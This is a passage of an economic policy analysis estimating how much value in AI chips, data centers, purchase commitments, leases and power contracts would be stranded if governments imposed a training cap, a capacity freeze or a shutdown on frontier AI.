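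Bogaart and colleagues also estimate that 72% of the computing power is in the United States. On that basis, about $770 billion of the running stock is there, and most claims over chips and buildings would arise under American law.

### The stock from chip counts

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents because one new chip does the work of several old ones. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of them were running, depending on how long installation takes.

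The count for 2026 has to be partly extrapolated from past sales growth. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5% of a total of about 4.5 million. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues, sales will reach 9 million in the third quarter of 2026 and 11 million in the fourth, bringing the cumulative total to 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December.

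Google's chips made up 22% of sales in late 2025. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) puts shipments of those chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If Google's share was still 22%, total sales that quarter were about 9 million H100-equivalents, which fits the earlier estimate.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives 12 million H100-equivalents for the 60 or so largest sites in July 2026 and calls that 27% of the world's deployed computing power. The world total would then be 44 million, but the sales trend gives only 33 million by midyear. Liang's 12 million includes sites under construction, which may explain the difference. With a one-quarter delay for installation, the sales trend puts 42 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2026.

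A data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips take a little over 200 megawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, so a gigawatt supports about 500,000 of them. Each does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, which makes a gigawatt's worth equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s.

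At that density, 42 million H100-equivalents need 34 gigawatts of data center capacity, which would cost about $1.5 trillion to build new. On the sales path above, the average chip in use at the end of 2026 is 1.2 years old. If hardware depreciates over six years and the rest over 20, the chips and data centers in use are worth $1.25 trillion.

That is $180 billion more than the estimate from spending. Part of the gap arises because the count values every chip at Nvidia's prices, which include a gross margin that Epoch AI puts at around 75%. Google and Amazon design the chips that provide more than a quarter of the world's new computing power, so they avoid that margin, although they pay their own suppliers. If their hardware costs 40% less per unit of computing, the count-based estimate falls by nearly $90 billion. Hyperscalers also rent many buildings, whose cost can appear on the landlord's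 books instead of in the tenant's capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not deduct retired chips, but this explains little of the gap because so few of the chips date from before 2024.

An estimate of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion seems reasonable for the running stock, though it could be off by 25% in either direction. The agreement between the two methods supports this estimate less than it appears to, because both draw on Nvidia's sales, the first to help set its AI shares and the second for its chip counts.

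### What a gigawatt costs

Published cost estimates range from $30 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, and much of the spread comes from whether the gigawatt refers to the servers' power or the whole facility's. Because of cooling and electrical losses, a site usually draws about 1.3 times as much power as its servers. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole facility. Techflie (2025) reported that the brokerage Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to AI chips.

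Newer hardware costs more. The manufacturer Foxconn expects data centers using Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation to cost $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A one-gigawatt site would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so the racks alone would cost $32 billion.

The table below divides Epoch AI's $44 billion. The chip cost uses Epoch AI's price range of $35,000 to $40,000 for a GB200. A full rack of 72 costs $3.2–3.5 million. The costs of electrical plant and cooling are based on Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which gives 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers, 4% for backup power and 4% for cooling. The last row is the remainder. The chip life is Epoch AI's range, and the other lives are typical engineering figures.

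| Part of the site | Cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $19 billion | 3–6 years |
| Rest of the racks | $4.5 billion | As long as the chips |
| Networking between racks, and storage | $6.5 billion | 5–6 years |
| Generators, transformers, backup power | $5 billion | 15–30 years |
| Cooling | $1.5 billion | 15–20 years |
| Building, land, labor and other equipment | $7.5 billion | Up to 40 years; land indefinitely |

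More than two-thirds of the money spent on a data center goes into parts that wear out or become outdated within about six years. A limit imposed late in that period would strand little except the building and its power equipment. But much of the current stock would still be in its first year, when the hardware retains most of its value.

### How fast AI chips lose value

Companies disagree about how long the hardware lasts. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers. Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years the same month.

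In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by depreciating AI hardware too slowly. He argued that the chips last two or three years and that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they last that long, and said that A100 chips, which date from 2020, were still heavily used. Both had a financial stake in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Burry had bet against its shares.

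The assumed life of the hardware has a large effect on reported profits. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Chip prices provide a check on depreciation that doesn't rely on company accounts. An H100 sold for about $31,000 in 2023. By late 2025, a GB300 with about 2.5 times the computing power cost roughly $43,000, or $17,000 per H100-equivalent. A two-year-old H100 should not have been worth much more than that, so its value had fallen by about 44%. This is close to the longer trend of AI chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year. The next table compares that trend with accounting lives of six and three years.

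| Age | Six-year accounting life | Three-year accounting life | Value if new chips improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 67% | 77% |
| 2 years | 67% | 33% | 59% |
| 3 years | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| 4 years | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| 5 years | 17% | 0% | 27% |

On this measure, a six-year life writes chips off a little too slowly for the first three years and then too fast, while a three-year life writes them off much too fast throughout. The trend overstates the value of old chips, because they use more electricity for the same work and some break. They also fall behind faster in inference than the count of 8-bit operations suggests. In Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer chips are particularly good at that work. A life of four or five years is probably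 the best single assumption for a chip bought today.

H100 rents fell steeply between 2023 and 2025 as supply caught up with demand, but the market has since moved in chip owners' favor. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly rents for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer data center nearby. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI began filling it with chips in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium, but Anthropic evidently did not consider two-year-old chips obsolete.

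This is good evidence that old chips stay useful during a shortage, but that is when they are most likely to. In a glut, customers could choose newer chips that use less power, and the oldest chips would be the first to stop making money. Second-hand prices are not much more informative, because large owners seldom sell used AI chips, and the price of a few thousand in a normal market is a poor guide to what millions would sell for after a limit.

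### Could inference absorb the freed chips?

Under a training cap, the salvage value of the chips depends on how many the cap would idle and how many new customers want them. The best evidence on the first number covers five labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the computing power then running.

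In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Research and development took a larger share in 2024. If the other four labs also split theirs in half, the five used 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research and development, between 19% and 26% of the world's total. Other developers train models too, and the largest labs have since grown faster than the industry, so the share used for research and development may be higher at the end of 2026.

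A cap would free only part of this computing power. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Many of those experiments would be small enough for a cap to permit, though a lab would have less reason to run them if it could never train a larger successor. A quarter of the world's computing power is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of how much would need new work.

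Moving that quarter into inference and other permitted uses would raise the supply of computing for those uses by a third. If customers spent the same total on computing whatever its price, rents would fall by 25%. If demand responded twice as strongly to price, rents would fall by 13%, and if it responded half as strongly, by 44%.

These drops assume constant demand, but demand has been growing. The world's raw computing power grew 2.6 times in a year, a pace that adds a third in less than four months. Rents rose in 2026 despite this added supply. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand for chips as outstripping supply. If that continued, inference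 could absorb the freed chips within months.

However, much of the demand for inference has come from better models. Epoch AI links the surge in 2026 to coding and agents, which improved quickly as labs released new models. A training cap would stop or severely slow that improvement. Existing models could still spread to more companies and tasks, and most firms have probably not used all that current models can do, but nobody has observed demand for inference when models stay the same for years. New chips would also keep arriving until buyers cut their orders. Sales in the last quarter of 2026 alone should add about as much computing power as the cap would free.

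The most reasonable central guess seems to be that rents would fall by about a quarter and recover over a year or two. A realistic bad case is that a drop of that size would last.

### Half-built sites and chip factories

A company has usually spent much less on a half-built site than the site's size suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips, the most expensive part, typically arrive at the end of construction. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion of the $14 billion needed for a one-gigawatt building, and has bought no chips, when a capacity freeze makes the site useless for AI. If the land, grid connection and power equipment are worth $3 billion to someone else, the company loses $7 billion, assuming the finished site would have been worth no more than its cost. Transformers and generators should sell fairly well because other industries need them, although the owners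 of many canceled sites would be selling at once.

Under a freeze, owners whose chips have arrived but are not yet running would be worst off. If the rule protects only installed chips, a few weeks' delay in installation could cost them the hardware's entire value. The 11 million H100-equivalents on course to be sold in the last quarter of 2026 would cost about $270 billion with their servers and networking. Letting owners finish installing delivered chips, or use them to replace broken ones, would avoid much of that loss, but it would also reward companies that rushed to take delivery before the deadline.

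Less value is at stake in chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Its factories can also make chips for phones and computers, but demand for those could not fill all the capacity that AI would leave unused. If half of the $56 billion was for AI and a freeze halved the value of what it bought, the loss would be $14 billion, a little over 1% of the value of the chips and data centers in use. Losses on factories from earlier years would add to that. Lost orders would hurt the company more than the drop in its factories' value.

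### One gigawatt under three limits

Suppose a cloud company spent $44 billion on a site with one gigawatt of server power, which opened a year ago. The chips have four years of useful life left. To value the site, the company needs to forecast the rent it will earn.

Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that chips and building together rent for $10–15 million a year per megawatt of power the site draws. This site draws 1.3 megawatts for each megawatt of servers, so the midpoint of that range gives about $16 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume more, nearly $200 million a month for a 100-megawatt site, or nearly $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. The example assumes rent of $15 billion in the first year, falling by 20% a year as better chips reach the market. Running costs are $1.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts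 for $0.6 billion of that on Epoch AI's assumptions, though Foxconn puts the power bill at $1.3 billion.

After running costs, the chips earn $13.5 billion in the first year, then $10.5 billion, $8.1 billion and $6.2 billion. At a 10% discount rate, these earnings are worth $31 billion today. When the chips wear out, the company will still own a building and power equipment worth $10.5 billion, which is worth $7 billion today at the same rate. Without a limit, the site is therefore worth $38 billion, almost exactly its book value if the hardware is depreciated over six years.

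An owner could cite a much higher figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100-megawatt American site at about $10 billion over its life, or $100 billion per gigawatt. But their model covers 12 years of operation and adds a further value at the end. No chip in the building today will last that long, so much of the $100 billion depends on hardware the owner has yet to buy.

Under the training cap, the site is used only for inference. If rents are 25% below the baseline in the first year, 10% below in the second and back at the baseline after that, the company loses $4 billion. If they stay 25% below for all four years, it loses $9 billion. The example assumes the cap doesn't change the building's value, which is optimistic if demand for AI stops growing.

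The capacity freeze also cuts rent by 25% at first, to $11.25 billion a year, because it includes the cap. But better chips no longer arrive to push rent down further, so even if rent never rises again, the four years of earnings are worth $31 billion. The building loses value because the company cannot refill it with new chips. If it is worth a third as much for other purposes, the company loses $5 billion in total. But if the chips keep working for two more years at the same rent, the site is worth $44 billion and the company gains $6 billion from the freeze. Growing demand would make the gain larger.

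Under the shutdown, the chips earn nothing and have almost no scrap value. The building, land and power equipment have a book value of $13 billion and might sell for a third of that, about $4 billion, so the company loses $34 billion.

| Value today | No limit | Training cap | Capacity freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the chips | $31 billion | $22–27 billion | $31–42 billion | Nothing |
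| Building, land and power equipment | $7 billion | $7 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Whole site | $38 billion | $29–34 billion | $33–44 billion | $4 billion |
| Stranded value | | $4–9 billion | Loss of $5 billion to gain of $6 billion | $34 billion |

Salvage value is about 75% to 90% of the site's value under the cap, at least 85% under the freeze and about 10% under the shutdown. The building is worth more under the shutdown than under the freeze because the owner can sell it immediately instead of waiting for the chips to wear out.

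The shutdown figure assumes that the company cannot sell the chips abroad. If the United States acted alone and allowed exports, the chips would have some resale value, but probably much less than their current price. The United States has 72% of the world's computing power, so buyers elsewhere would have to absorb more than two and a half times what they already own and find the buildings and electricity to run it. Allowing exports would also defeat much of the purpose of the shutdown.

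## Equipment orders, leases and computing contracts not yet carried out

The chips and data centers in use are worth a little over $1 trillion, and the largest buyers have signed further contracts worth almost three times that much. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 Bloomberg count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The five companies had agreed to pay $1.3 trillion for leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as servers, buildings and energy. A limit on frontier AI would prevent suppliers from carrying out some of these contracts and make others less useful to the buyer. The loss would be much smaller than $3.2 trillion, mainly because suppliers have not yet spent most of the money needed to deliver.

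### Why commitments exceed yearly spending

Four of these five companies expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, less than a quarter of what the five have committed. The commitments are larger partly because the contracts cover many years. A company that rents a building for 20 years at $1 billion a year reports a commitment of $20 billion as soon as it signs. Some of the data center leases run for 30 years.

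Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes hyperscalers and chipmakers signing long, expensive contracts to secure scarce memory chips, buildings and power. These contracts make it much harder for the companies to cut spending quickly if demand for AI disappoints, as investors had assumed they could. Alphabet has $213 billion of purchases due within 12 months, more than its entire 2026 capital budget.

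Most of these sums do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Accountants record an order when the supplier delivers, because the buyer owes nothing until then, and they record a lease when it begins. Before that, the amounts appear only in notes to the accounts, where they have grown very fast. Meta's note for March 2026, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), lists $183 billion of leases not yet begun and $238 billion of other contracts. By September the combined total had almost doubled, to $810 billion.

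Other counts also come to about $3 trillion. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, details an August Wall Street Journal analysis of nine companies, which found $1.2 trillion of leases not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of purchases, compared with about $600 billion of capital spending over the previous year. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a similar total from the bank Morgan Stanley for seven companies. The totals agree partly by coincidence, because they cover different companies and dates. The Journal's nine include the chip designers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, so its total can count the same spending twice. If Alphabet orders chips from Broadcom and Broadcom orders their manufacture, the total includes both orders, although Alphabet's payment covers the manufacturing.

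### What Alphabet, Meta and Amazon report

Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compares the three companies' filings for the end of September 2026.

| | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $924 billion | $455 billion | $254 billion |
| Leases not yet begun | $131 billion | $356 billion | $165 billion |
| Contracts with variable amounts | Multiyear ones at their maximum | At their minimum | At their minimum |
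| Open purchase orders | Included | Only if non-cancelable | Left out if generally cancelable |
| Items unrelated to AI | Video and other content | Consumer hardware | Video and other content, some software |

The columns add up to $2.3 trillion, but the sum has no clear meaning because the companies count variable contracts differently. If a contract required a company to buy at least $10 billion of memory chips and possibly as much as $30 billion, Alphabet would report $30 billion and Meta $10 billion. Alphabet also seems to have changed its method since June, when it counted variable contracts at their minimum, so some of the increase since then may come from that change.

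About $122 billion of Alphabet's purchases consist mostly of open orders, while Amazon's total excludes the kind of open order that a buyer can generally cancel. Alphabet also buys parts for AI systems that it sells to other companies, so its total covers more than its own data centers. Meta's headline figure of $825 billion includes up to $15 billion of cloud computing that it may never have to buy.

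Microsoft's quarterly filing gives no total for purchase commitments. Subtracting the three companies' figures from Bloomberg's count leaves roughly $650 billion of leases and $270 billion of purchases for Microsoft and Oracle together. These two seem to rely on landlords much more than Alphabet does, so their contracts would produce a different kind of loss.

### When a new law gets in the way

A buyer that merely changes its mind usually has to pay. A new law can release it, depending on what exactly the law forbids.

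If a law bans the sale of new AI chips, the chipmaker cannot deliver them. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller when obeying a government rule makes delivery impracticable. The buyer then pays nothing for the missing chips and can usually recover its deposit. The chipmaker bears most of the loss, which is its expected profit plus whatever it has spent on parts it can't use elsewhere.

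If the law instead bans the installation of new chips, the chipmaker can still deliver them and demand payment. To avoid paying, the buyer would have to argue frustration of purpose, a doctrine that ends a contract when an unforeseen event destroys nearly all its value to one side. Courts seldom accept this argument. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site to sell new cars a few months before the government restricted their sale because of the war. The landlord offered to lower the rent and allow other uses, but the tenant left. The California Supreme Court held the tenant to the lease because the site was still useful and the tenant could have foreseen the restrictions. Technology companies would face the same objection about foreseeability, because researchers have been publishing draft AI treaties since 2025.

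Two laws that keep the same chips from running could therefore differ in whether the buyer or the chipmaker bears the loss. Governments that want chipmakers to share the loss should ban sales as well as installation.

Large contracts often specify who bears these losses. A force majeure clause suspends or ends the parties' duties after events outside their control, which may include government orders, but the duty to pay money often remains. The supplier then bears the cost of waiting but still collects for what it has already delivered. A change-of-law clause sets who pays when a new rule raises costs, and it may let one side renegotiate or end the contract. A termination fee lets the buyer end the contract for a set price, and the supplier loses whatever the fee does not cover. Alphabet's energy contracts generally include such fees.

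Outsiders can't tell how common each of these clauses is in AI contracts. BTW Media notes that Meta does not disclose, in aggregate, the protections that determine who pays if a site opens late. Those protections could also matter a great deal after a freeze.

Resale can reduce the loss whatever the contract's terms. A supplier that sues a buyer for breach must normally subtract from its claim what it earned, or could have earned, by selling to someone else. Under Meta's $15 billion cloud contract, Meta's obligation may similarly shrink if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. Meta might owe nothing during a shortage, but after a training cap the provider would probably get less for the capacity, so Meta could have to pay more just as its own need for computing fell.

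A training cap would make few of these contracts illegal, so buyers would still have to buy the equipment at the prices they agreed to when they expected to train larger models. They would bear most of the loss, at least until they renegotiated.

### How much of the $3.2 trillion is at stake

Suppose a capacity freeze begins in early 2027 and ends three contracts, each with $100 million in promised payments. A landlord would have received rent for 20 years starting in 2029, a chipmaker would have delivered equipment over four years, and a cloud company would have provided computing for five years starting in 2028. The table uses a 10% discount rate and assumes the buyers expected no profit beyond what they paid.

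| | Lease | Equipment order | Cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, present value | $35 million | $79 million | $69 million |
| Costs the supplier can still avoid | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| Resale value of what it has bought | $4 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Loss | $11 million | $51 million | $19 million |
| Part of the loss already spent | $6 million | $7 million | $10 million |

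The lease loses little because most of the rent is far in the future and the landlord has barely started building. This timing is realistic, since Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for December 2025 lists $96 billion of leases not yet begun, with $62 billion due after 2030. The equipment order loses much more because chip designers have very high margins. The example assumes a margin of about 55%, well below Nvidia's 75%, because orders also include less profitable equipment.

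The companies don't publish a breakdown of the $3.2 trillion, so applying these rates to all of it requires an assumed one. A plausible split is $1.3 trillion for leases, $1.2 trillion for equipment, $0.4 trillion for cloud computing, and $0.3 trillion for energy, video rights and other items that this estimate leaves out. The freeze would then strand about $830 billion, or 26% of the $3.2 trillion. About $200 billion of that is money suppliers have already spent and could not recover, and the other $630 billion is profit they expected on goods and services they had not yet provided.

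The $630 billion is by far the less certain part. It would be smaller if Alphabet never bought the maximum its contracts allow, or if a slump would have forced suppliers to cut prices anyway. It also overlaps with the value of suppliers' shares, because investors already count on these profits. Whether governments owe compensation for lost profits is a separate legal question, and the answer could change the bill more than any assumption in the table.

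The one-gigawatt site example suggests that a training cap would cut the value of equipment by 11–24%. At those rates, the equipment and cloud contracts would lose roughly $130–290 billion, and buyers would bear most of that loss. The loss would be smaller if rents had recovered by the time most of the equipment arrived. A shutdown would strand about as much value as a freeze, because suppliers could not carry out the contracts in either case.

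### Chipmakers and their suppliers

A chipmaker has to order manufacturing capacity and memory long before it delivers a chip. Nvidia reported about $50 billion of such supply commitments in October 2025, and they have probably grown considerably since. Even if a freeze excuses Nvidia from delivering to its customers, Nvidia still has to settle with its suppliers. The suppliers may have their own defense if the law bans making AI chips, but an order for ordinary memory remains lawful even when the buyer no longer needs the memory.

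American export controls have already tested this on a small scale. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2026* (2025) reports that the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations, could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge was about 43% of the actual and expected lost sales over the two quarters.

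That rate is much higher than the 7% of spending wasted on the equipment order in the table, but the two are compatible. The H20 chips were finished or close to it, while nobody has started making most of the chips in a four-year order. Half a year of deliveries is an eighth of such an order. If 43% of that eighth were wasted, the supplier would lose about $5 million per $100 million ordered.

Nvidia reduced its loss by reusing some materials, and later sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China. Both would be much harder under an international freeze that covered every advanced AI chip.

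### Labs and the companies that supply them

Labs have signed some of the largest computing contracts, and many of these are in the cloud companies' backlogs. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Belcourt, a site that analyzes company results, puts the backlog of Amazon's cloud division at $364 billion in early 2026, excluding a new contract with Anthropic for more than $100 billion. Alphabet's backlog reached $568 billion in September (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

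A take-or-pay term protects a cloud company only as long as the lab can pay. TweakTown cites the Financial Times's view that whether the large companies' AI spending succeeds depends on OpenAI and Anthropic continuing to raise money for their growing commitments. A training cap would threaten that fundraising even if the labs' existing models kept bringing in revenue, because investors have been paying for future models too.

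Suppose a lab owes a cloud company $20 billion a year and can pay only $14 billion once investors withdraw. The cloud company takes back 30% of the capacity and rents it to others at a 25% discount, for $4.5 billion. It loses $1.5 billion a year instead of the $6 billion the lab failed to pay. Under a shutdown, the cloud company would have no one to rent to and the lab would have no revenue, so the cloud company could claim the full $20 billion but collect very little of it.

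Some large companies have also guaranteed other companies' payments. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet guarantees up to $48 billion of rent that other firms owe to data center owners, and has promised $27.7 billion of further guarantees. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and may use the building or sublet it. In some cases it can also end the guarantee with a single payment. Its loss is therefore the rent minus what the space is worth to it or to a new tenant. That difference may be small in ordinary times, but a limit would cause many tenants to default at once while also reducing the value of the space.

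Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a computing venture, alongside the investment firm Blackstone. Crux accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog and $10 billion of the guarantees Alphabet has yet to sign. If Crux failed, Alphabet could lose a customer, part of its investment and the money it paid under the guarantees. These losses could partly overlap.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

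Hyperion, a huge data center that Meta is developing in Louisiana, shows that a company's disclosed commitment can differ greatly from what it stands to lose. Meta announced in October 2025 that a joint venture would own the site, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital holding 80% and Meta holding 20%. The buildings and their long-lived power and cooling equipment were to cost about $27 billion. Bondholders provided much of the money, and Meta will lease the site.

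The lease begins in 2029 and lasts four years, though Meta can extend it to up to 20 years. As 凤凰网 explains, Meta has promised to make up bondholders' losses if it does not stay for the full 20 years. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability for it. Its disclosed commitment is about $12.3 billion, the rent for the first term.

Suppose a shutdown makes the site useless to Meta, which leaves when the first lease term ends in 2033. The joint venture still owes bondholders $24 billion. The site would have been worth that much without the shutdown but now sells for $8 billion, so the stranded value is $16 billion. If the guarantee covers it all, Meta pays the $16 billion. By then Meta would have paid the $12.3 billion of rent, so its disclosed lease commitment would have fallen to zero just before the guarantee payment came due. Without the guarantee, bondholders would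 have lost the $16 billion instead.

An earlier limit would strand less. If a freeze stopped construction in 2027, after the joint venture had spent $12 billion, and the site could be sold for $4 billion, the stranded value would be $8 billion. The venture would not have to spend the remaining $15 billion. Who bore the $8 billion loss would depend on whether the guarantee covers a data center that never opened.

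It would also be difficult to decide how many years a compensation claim for Hyperion should cover. The owners could expect only four years of rent under the reasoning American regulators used for electricity customers who could leave after giving notice. The owners would reply that investors lent for much longer because Meta guaranteed them against an early exit. Meta could claim the cost of that guarantee, arguing that it would have renewed the lease if the law had allowed it to use the site. Governments should pay only one of these claims, since both arise from the same empty buildings.

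### Lenders and the wider risk

Neoclouds are more fragile than Meta because they have less income from other businesses. CoreWeave owes about $50 billion, and one of its bonds yielded close to 15% in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). If government bonds yield between 4% and 5% and lenders expect to recover 40% after a default, a 15% yield implies up to a 17% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because part of the yield compensates lenders for taking risk.

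Lenders had already taken part of the loss before any limit. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% interest on $100 is worth about $80 when investors demand a 15% return. If a limit then cut its value to $40, the stranded value would be $40, although the lender might well claim $60, measured from the original $100 loan. Bond prices from before the limit was announced could help set the baseline, unless investors already expected it.

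The largest cloud companies were also on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one part of the market more likely to spread. It was concerned that AI might not deliver the expected profits, but a sudden limit on AI could cause the same kind of stress.

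If a lab stopped paying, a neocloud might miss its loan payments, and its lenders might then refuse to refinance other data centers that were still fully rented to inference customers. Sound companies could fail for lack of credit, and the losses could far exceed the value of the contracts that the limit ended. Temporary loans to companies with enough permitted work might prevent much of this damage, and governments would get most of the money back if inference rents recovered.

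## Power contracts and power plants

Energy is probably a small part of the $3.2 trillion that the largest buyers have committed to spend. Unlike a chip order, electricity that a data center no longer needs can be used by homes and factories, but they often can't use the substation and lines that a utility built to reach the site. An estimate of stranded value therefore has to treat power and site equipment separately and show who must keep paying for each.

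### How data centers get electricity

A power purchase agreement is a long contract to buy electricity from a particular plant or supplier, often at a fixed price. Alphabet's agreements as of the end of June 2026 last from two to 26 years, with obligations until 2054, and generally have take-or-pay minimums and substantial termination fees. If a data center closes, the buyer keeps paying or pays the termination fee. The power company loses money only if the fee is too low or the buyer cannot pay.

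Many data centers buy power from the local utility under a tariff, a public schedule of prices and terms that a regulator has approved. Utilities have recently written many special tariffs for very large customers. CoBank's *Rate design* counts 53 proposed or approved for 2025. In a study of 55 such tariffs and frameworks by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, summarized by the American Public Power Association, the median minimum contract term was 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, compared with five years in earlier ones. During that term the customer owes a minimum payment even if it uses no power.

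Developers who can't wait for a grid connection may build power plants on site, usually gas-fired. Some technology companies have also signed contracts that pay for restarting or expanding nuclear plants. Most of these arrangements also need new grid equipment, which the customer may pay for up front or through its bills over many years.

| Arrangement | Usual length | Who pays if the demand disappears |
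|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | Two to 26 years at Alphabet | The buyer, up to the minimum or the termination fee; then the power company |
| Utility tariff | At least 12 years in a typical recent tariff | The data center until the term ends; then other customers or the utility's shareholders |
| Plant on site | Life of the plant | The plant's owner, or the data center if it guaranteed the payments |
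| Restarted or new nuclear plant | 20 years for Three Mile Island | The buyer; then the plant's owner and lenders |
| Grid upgrades | Lines last 40 years or more | The data center if it paid up front; otherwise mostly other customers |

The largest published figures for planned capacity overstate what a limit could strand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Speed to Power* (2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas grid company, had large customers waiting to connect more than 180 gigawatts of demand in May 2026. That is roughly twice the Texas grid's record demand, so most of these projects will never be built. A developer with a project only in a queue has usually spent little on power. The utility AEP Ohio, for example, charges at most $100,000 to study a request. Georgia Power's figure of 15 gigawatts is more relevant because it comes from customers that have committed to taking service.

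### A 500-megawatt agreement

Suppose a cloud company has a contract with 15 years left to buy 500 megawatts around the clock at $70 per megawatt-hour. The price is invented but realistic. The consultancy E3 calculated that large customers of several utilities would pay about $65 to $95 per megawatt-hour in total, including grid charges.

The company buys 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year for $307 million, or $4.6 billion over the remaining 15 years. If a shutdown closes its data center, the company still has to pay for the power but can resell it for $50 a megawatt-hour, so it recovers $219 million a year and loses $88 million. At a 10% discount rate, the 15 years of losses have a present value of $0.67 billion, about a seventh of the $4.6 billion it owed.

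This loss adds to the loss on the data center itself. The earlier estimate for a one-gigawatt site assumed that a company stops paying for electricity when its chips stop running. Under this agreement it saves only $50 of every $70, so the estimate has to include the other $20. Including the whole contract would ignore the power the company can still sell.

| Resale price per megawatt-hour | Loss per year | Stranded value today |
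|---|---|---|
| $30 | $175 million | $1.33 billion |
| $50 | $88 million | $0.67 billion |
| $70 | None | None |
| $85 | Gain of $66 million | Gain of $0.50 billion |

A company that closes its data center and resells the electricity it contracted for loses nothing on the contract if the market price equals the contract price. If it signed before power prices rose, it could make money. Governments should subtract that gain from any compensation the company claims for its chips.

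The loss on power would also be close to zero under a training cap if the site switched to inference, because it would still need the electricity. A capacity freeze would leave existing sites running and would mainly affect power agreements for planned data centers that companies could no longer build.

The right resale price for electricity is the price after the limit takes effect. *What to know about Trump's AI deal* (Long and Behr 2026) cites an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centers use 4% to 5% of American electricity. Shutting down AI would free only part of that, so the national effect on prices might be modest, but prices could fall sharply in regions with many data centers.

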